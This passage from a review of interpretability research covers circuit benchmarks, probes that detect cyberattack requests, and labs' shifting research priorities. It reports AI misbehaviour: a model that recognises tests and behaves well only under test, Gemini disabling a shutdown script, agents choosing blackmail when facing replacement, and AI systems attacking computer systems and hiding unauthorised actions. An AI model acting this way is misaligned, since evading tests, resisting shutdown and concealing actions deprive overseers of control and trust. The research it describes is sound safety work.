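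Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a known circuit, so they could check whether each method found the right connections. They measured this by AUROC, on which guessing scores about 0.5. The overall winner scored 0.71 and a closely related method scored 0.81. Patching every connection exactly scored only 0.28, although the gradient methods approximate it. The researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. A method can therefore find circuits that closely match a model's behaviour and still misidentify which connections the model uses.

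In the variables track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its intermediate values inside the model. For example, a model might carry a one when adding 17 and 25, but it would not need to when adding 30 and 47. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, they can insert the value from the second sum into the first, and the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these swaps that produce the expected output.

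| Variable and model | Distributed alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Letter of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

These figures are averages over layers, and "neurons" means single entries of an activation. Distributed alignment search scored highest on most variables, which is unsurprising because it learns directions by training on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses to score it. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because the same procedure selected both, and SAE features usually did no better than neurons. No method found convincing evidence that the models represent a carried one, so they may add in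 some other way.

Later in 2025, three teams entered new circuit methods in a public competition, and one team entered two methods for finding variables. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that combining several methods raised the performance measure for GPT2-Small on the names task from the previous best of 2.30 to 2.43. Another team got circuits that matched the models more closely by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, but no method did best on both measures.

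The two new methods for finding variables allowed more flexible transformations of the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the score for a city's continent from 75 to 84 and for its country from 58 to 70. But the simpler method did no better than distributed alignment search on the carried 1. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. Control tasks showed that powerful probes have the same weakness.

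### Many explanations for one network

Even an explanation that passes every intervention test may not be the only one that does. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that met the criteria in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

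Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "one without the other".

The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85. They then counted the ways to label the neurons in each part as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found about 536 per part on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swapping an intermediate value always had the predicted effect. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

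Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

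These totals are high partly because the counting was generous. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers on its own, so some of the 85 might fail a test of completeness. The same algorithm in two places also counted as two explanations. But the 159 matches had passed every swap, so researchers could not use this kind of intervention to choose between the two algorithms. Selecting the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one either. Nobody can search a large language model this thoroughly, but the two automated methods that Li and Subramani compared also found different circuits for the same task.

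### Do two models use the same algorithm?

It may be easier to tell whether two models work the same way than to describe how either works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) consider two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two models, they make variants of each by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variants or those of the other model.

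Each round makes this comparison twice, once for each model, and s counts how often the model's own variant is at least as close. After n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models use the same algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss. Over 100 rounds, s might be 104 out of 200, which gives a congruity of 0.96. If their algorithms differ, a model's own variant should nearly always be closer, so s might be 195, which gives a congruity of 0.05.

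Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models for each. Congruity was high for models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models and 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

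They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the names task, where earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times larger. But Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit to make the variants, so any errors in finding the circuit also affect the test. The test also can't show which algorithm the models share.

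### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation is more valuable if it predicts what a model will do in untested situations. For the Harvard-led study *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, it must also never close a bracket that hasn't been opened. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()(", and the training data left out strings such as "())(", which only the counting rule accepts. All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but they disagreed about the omitted strings.

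The researchers tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. In some models, a head at the end of the string distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened, such as the third bracket in "())(", from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the omitted strings, as the nesting rule requires. Two-layer models tended to follow the nesting rule anyway, but the researchers found that attention patterns improved on predictions from the training settings alone.

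The prediction failed more often in the other direction. About 32% of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no such head on familiar strings. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that transformers can handle nested brackets with many attention patterns, even uniform ones, which helps to explain the missing heads. The absence of a recognisable pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't follow the rule. The categories were also broad, since only three of the 270 models rejected every omitted string. Another 18 models, all with one layer, judged the omitted strings by their first bracket alone. That rule would have failed on the training data, and a test for nesting heads could not have revealed it.

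A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. It predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences from whether the model had a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does". This test found 85% of the models that followed the hierarchical rule, but 24% of the models it picked out didn't follow that rule.

Li and colleagues then made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. If the nesting heads carried out the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less closely after this change. Models with one type of nesting head did. Models with another type, which switched its attention depending on how the string ended, followed the rule more closely. The presence of these heads predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the heads worked against it.

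The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. A quarter of the heads of the second type also changed role, consistently favouring the opposite positions on unfamiliar strings.

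### Does the field need rules of inference?

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have good tools for observing networks but no shared rules for turning observations into claims about mechanisms. They propose that researchers first ask how far a result depends on the method of measurement, then consider five further questions:

- Is the neuron, feature or circuit under study the right unit for explaining this behaviour?
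- Does the network use the information, or only hold it?
- What job does a component do, beyond having some effect?
- How do the jobs of different components depend on one another?
- Which parts of the explanation hold across inputs, training runs and models?

They argue largely from mistakes that neuroscientists have already made. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops it singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The silencing disrupted other regions that depended on the silenced one, which made it look as if that region produced song. Removing an attention head can mislead in a similar way, because later heads may partly compensate.

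Experiments on mice show how to investigate the links between components. Before a mouse moves, an area in each half of its brain prepares the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, neither side recovered in time for the movement. Researchers needed both experiments to learn that each side could restore the other.

Applying these rules would have caught some of the errors described above. For instance, asking what a component's job is separates the bracket heads that carry out the nesting rule from those that oppose it. But the rules don't specify how much evidence is enough or guarantee a unique answer. Looking for what stays the same across training runs might eliminate some of the rival explanations for XOR, but two algorithms that match one network perfectly could both match the networks from other runs too.

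One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control a network. Critics of distributed alignment search argued that it can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, in part, that its explanations could still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

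The bracket study supports this reply for prediction, since attention patterns forecast a model's rule even when they didn't produce it. But it also shows that prediction isn't enough for control, because an engineer who disabled the heads that predicted the nesting rule, hoping to stop the model from following it, could have strengthened the rule instead. Li and colleagues could confirm their forecast only because they had many models whose behaviour on the omitted strings they could measure. A company with one large model has no such population to check against when the model faces inputs the company hasn't thought of, so it has more reason to find out what the heads do.

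## Should the goal be full understanding or answers to practical questions?

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was no longer aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. It would choose practical problems that suited its skills and judge its research by whether that research helped solve them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the team's reasons. The team's overall purpose is to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, where AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

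### Why the team changed course

Part of the reason was the team's disappointment that, in its view, neither its own work nor other people's had brought full reverse engineering within reach. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still make significant errors when they rebuild activations, and these errors show no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate when a researcher disables a component, so interventions give unclear results. Modern models also choose words partly at random, use outside tools and work over many turns, so an account of one pass through the layers leaves out much of what they do.

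The team had also come to distrust its own measures of progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often trying to reduce their errors without using more latents, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what an SAE with that error would be good for. The team learned far more from practical tests, in which linear probes mostly outperformed SAEs, and then gave SAEs a lower priority. It did not dismiss them, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after the announcement.

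Meanwhile, models have become more interesting to study because some now deceive users, cheat on tasks or detect that someone is testing them. Researchers can also train such behaviour into a model and check whether their methods find it.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thinks his most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". Nanda's team takes a milder position in writing. They call full reverse engineering one bet among several and do not ask everyone to stop pursuing it, but they think an additional researcher would usually achieve more by working on practical problems. They also want ambitious projects to face the same practical tests as other work.

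### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team uses "North Star" to mean an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well if researchers achieved it. It usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly. A "proxy task" is a test on today's models that shows whether researchers are getting closer. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make anyone believe researchers had made progress towards the North Star.

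Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The North Star here is to stop models from behaving differently during tests, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

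Subtracting a vector might also cause bad behaviour rather than reveal it, and Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The 8% is strong evidence about the model's normal behaviour only if subtracting the vector changes little besides the model's belief that it is being tested.

A proxy task can also become a poor guide when researchers try too hard to do well on it. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss the lies of a model that never writes anything like that. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which success on the task could fail to serve the goal.

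### One project from goal to test

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised through MATS, started with the broad aim of improving how developers fine-tune models (train them further on a narrower set of examples). Sometimes every example contains a misleading cue that developers can't realistically remove. For instance, a capable model might detect hints that it is in a training environment and learn to behave well only when those hints are present. The two researchers' guiding goal was to control what a model learns in such cases.

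For a proxy task, they used data in which all the examples contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, including one that removed unwanted concepts from the gradients. They eventually succeeded by removing the concepts from the activations during training. For a concept with direction u, a vector of length 1, this turns an activation h into

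h′ = h − (h · u)u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the part of h that lies along u leaves (0, 4). The later layers receive nothing along that direction, so training can't teach them to rely on it. The method also prevented cases of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave much more widely.

The team recommends "method minimalism", trying the simplest methods first and complicated ones only when those fail. It followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and had been told that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and some models did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

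The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation there and did not examine the model's activations.

Researchers can also start a project without a proxy task, following their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests what they have found. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, compared a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its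 work. The base model could also check its work fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait".

They guessed that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To test this explanation, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

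### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

The team's work on probes has already influenced a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash asks for help with a cyberattack. Training a model to refuse such requests is not reliable enough. A second language model could check every prompt, but this might double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little to that cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes.

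The probe must also not block legitimate work. A security engineer who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach happened or wants code checked for weaknesses may sound much like an attacker.

Gemini produces an activation for every token, and the probe has to combine them into one score. A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × (w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations at one middle layer, and w is the probe's weight vector. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average score is 2, and the probe flags the request. If the same request is in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses it.

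An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the score for the short prompt rises to almost 5. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. In a prompt with 900,000 harmless tokens, the 20 harmful ones would receive only 0.3% of the total weight, and the score would be −0.98.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by using only the highest-scoring token. With several attention heads, it adds up the highest score from each. The harmful request then scores 5 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. If this happened independently to one token in a million, 59% of prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token.

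The design they selected for further tests is a compromise. It moves a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result. Text outside the window can't dilute a harmful request, and one odd token usually has less influence because it is averaged with nine others.

They trained every probe in this table on short prompts, except the one marked otherwise. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

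| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
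| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The overall error combines results from nine sets of prompts. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the researchers wanted almost never to disturb ordinary users. The attention probe did well after training on long prompts, but training it this way took 22 times as much compute. The windowed design did nearly as well without the extra compute.

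Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but its error was 2.50%, slightly higher than Flash's and Pro's. The uncertainty is large, so it is fairer to call the best probes comparable to the larger models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The weighting also makes the probes look better at catching attacks than they are. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%.

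Probes and language models work best together. In a cascade, the probe classifies prompts when its score is very low or very high and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the selected probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone. A cascade could have a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars again overlapped.

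All of these classifiers still missed some harmful requests that the researchers had disguised, and the new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

The findings have informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The long and multi-turn attacks in the tests were synthetic, so error rates may differ in real use. The probes explain very little about Gemini. Unlike the readings on Harvard's chatbot dashboard, they can be useful even if the information they detect never affects the model's behavior.

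### Which sentences in a model's reasoning matter?

Reading a model's written reasoning settled the shutdown case, but such text can mislead. A reasoning model picks each word partly at random, so any one text is only one of many it could have written. A sentence may also sound decisive but have no effect on the answer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Nanda, deal with this in *Thought Branches* by resampling. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and have the model continue from there many times. They then compare the runs in which the model wrote something different with runs that keep the original sentence:

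effect = P(outcome, sentence kept) − P(outcome, different sentence)

Suppose a model chooses an action in 62 of 100 runs with the original sentence and 60 of 100 without it. The effect is 0.02, so the sentence hardly affects the choice. If the action occurred in only 15 of the runs without the sentence, the effect would be 0.47.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns that a company plans to replace it and finds information it could use to blackmail an executive. Before choosing blackmail, some models write about preserving themselves, which looks like a motive. Resampling those sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. A single trace could not have shown this, because it contains both the stated motive and the blackmail whether or not one led to the other.

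A model may also restate an idea after a researcher removes it, which would make the idea seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Key planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

Other researchers had often tested reasoning by inserting their own sentences. In decision-making tasks, these edits had smaller and less stable effects than sentences resampled from the model, probably because a model responds differently to text it would not have generated.

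Resampling can even reveal influences that don't appear in the reasoning. An unmentioned hint about the answer in the prompt could shift the reasoning slightly at many points, and its influence persisted when the researchers removed the hint partway through.

The method needs many runs for each sentence, and it shows which parts of the text matter, not how the network produced them. It falls outside the field under both technical definitions of "mechanistic" because it doesn't examine weights or activations. Google DeepMind's team likewise describes its new strategy as a whole as broader than mechanistic interpretability. The team considers reasoning models a particularly promising subject because random sampling makes many standard techniques ineffective, including those that need gradients.

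### Anthropic's similar shift

Resampling is less informative when a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team needs tools that read activations directly.

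For most of its history, that team mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into readable components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two practical priorities are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding causes has become urgent because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, or which part of its situation influenced its decision.

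Anthropic is continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It is also trying to describe models' thinking at levels of abstraction other than individual components. The work on generalisation has a practical aim, which is to predict how the company's training will affect the alignment of later models.

The two companies have therefore moved in the same direction, but they choose projects differently. According to Google DeepMind's team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but less useful during the research. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, with no clear target. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it before asking whether holding the model to that direction would make it more resistant to jailbreaks.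 Nanda and his colleagues think this freedom suits a team with early access to new models and unusually good judgement, but they do not recommend it to most researchers.

Anthropic's practical work can also produce new general methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training should make the descriptions more informative. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

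The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks matter more for this method than for a probe, because a fluent sentence can be convincing even when it is wrong.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

Thomas Fel still wants full understanding. He told Lang that success would mean taking a trained model's weights and producing "a structured, minimal description of the computation it is performing". A researcher should be able to inspect and criticise the description, and learn from it why the model makes a prediction.

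Fel compares a network to a program that training has written in a language nobody can read yet. He thinks his work on how concepts are arranged has uncovered some of the syntax, and he now wants to find the algorithm. He is encouraged that a few repeated blocks can imitate a large vision model. This suggests to him that the algorithm is compact, though a compact algorithm could still be hard to read.

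He is also unsure how far such findings carry over to other models. On good days he thinks of comparative anatomy, in which species differ but share structural principles, but at night he sometimes worries that researchers will have to start again with each new model.

Many researchers at Brown and Harvard study networks to learn about language, vision or learning in general, so they still have questions to answer once a detector works. Google DeepMind's team accepts that North Stars matter less for such scientific aims, but it still wants researchers to test their ideas on objective tasks.

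The team is more sceptical about academics' choice of models. It holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because these models may have quirks that leading models lack. Much of the work on circuits used such models. That is a serious problem for research meant to make today's chatbots safer. It is a smaller problem for research meant to show that a network can learn a rule without having it built in, because one small network is enough to show this.

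Other researchers think full understanding has become more realistic because AI agents can now do much of the work. Cammarata wants the field to return to studying a network's own neurons and circuits, with agents running experiments at a scale people could not manage. He also reports that neurons are similarly readable in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

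Automation already works on narrower problems. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for better probe designs. One of its designs had an overall error of 2.53%, about the same as the researchers' own best design. But AlphaEvolve had a numerical score to improve, and there is no agreed score for how well someone understands a network.

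Using neurons as the unit of study may at least have practical benefits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. They also used neurons to find evidence that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who measured only whether the model still answered dangerous questions could have missed this.

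### Will practical work last?

One objection to focusing on practical questions is that nobody can plan a breakthrough. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them, and had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The same reader worried that AI safety researchers had settled for small improvements and no longer tried to understand intelligence. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk even if none solved the whole problem.

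Nanda's team concedes in an appendix that the objection might be right. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, but they agree that some of the field should do it. They think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, so a shift towards practical work would improve the balance. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in December 2025 because Anthropic has since made a similar shift, although universities still do a good deal of basic research.

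A second objection is that results on today's models may not apply to the systems that matter most. The team expects the first truly dangerous AI to resemble current language models, and thinks that if it does not, researchers who follow the latest models will be able to adapt. The team adds that much basic research on networks does not transfer either, and would give priority to topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as superposition.

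The Gemini probes show how easily transfer can fail. A probe that worked on short prompts missed most attacks in long ones, even though the model and the type of attack were the same. The researchers found this problem by testing for it, which supports the team's emphasis on practical tests, but they can't run a similar test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The method, such as combining token scores within short windows, is most likely to carry over, since developers would have to retrain the probe itself for a new model. The team says more generally that safety work on current models mostly teaches researchers which methods work.

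*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a third criticism. It argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that scores best on the tests will survive, whether or not it led to any understanding. The team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Researchers can also test understanding by predicting how a model will respond to a small change in its prompt.

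That answers the criticism only for projects whose question is itself about understanding. In the shutdown case, the team wanted to know whether Gemini was misaligned or merely confused, and a clearer prompt was enough to find out. The team did not learn how Gemini weighs two conflicting instructions, or whether it would resolve a different conflict the same way.
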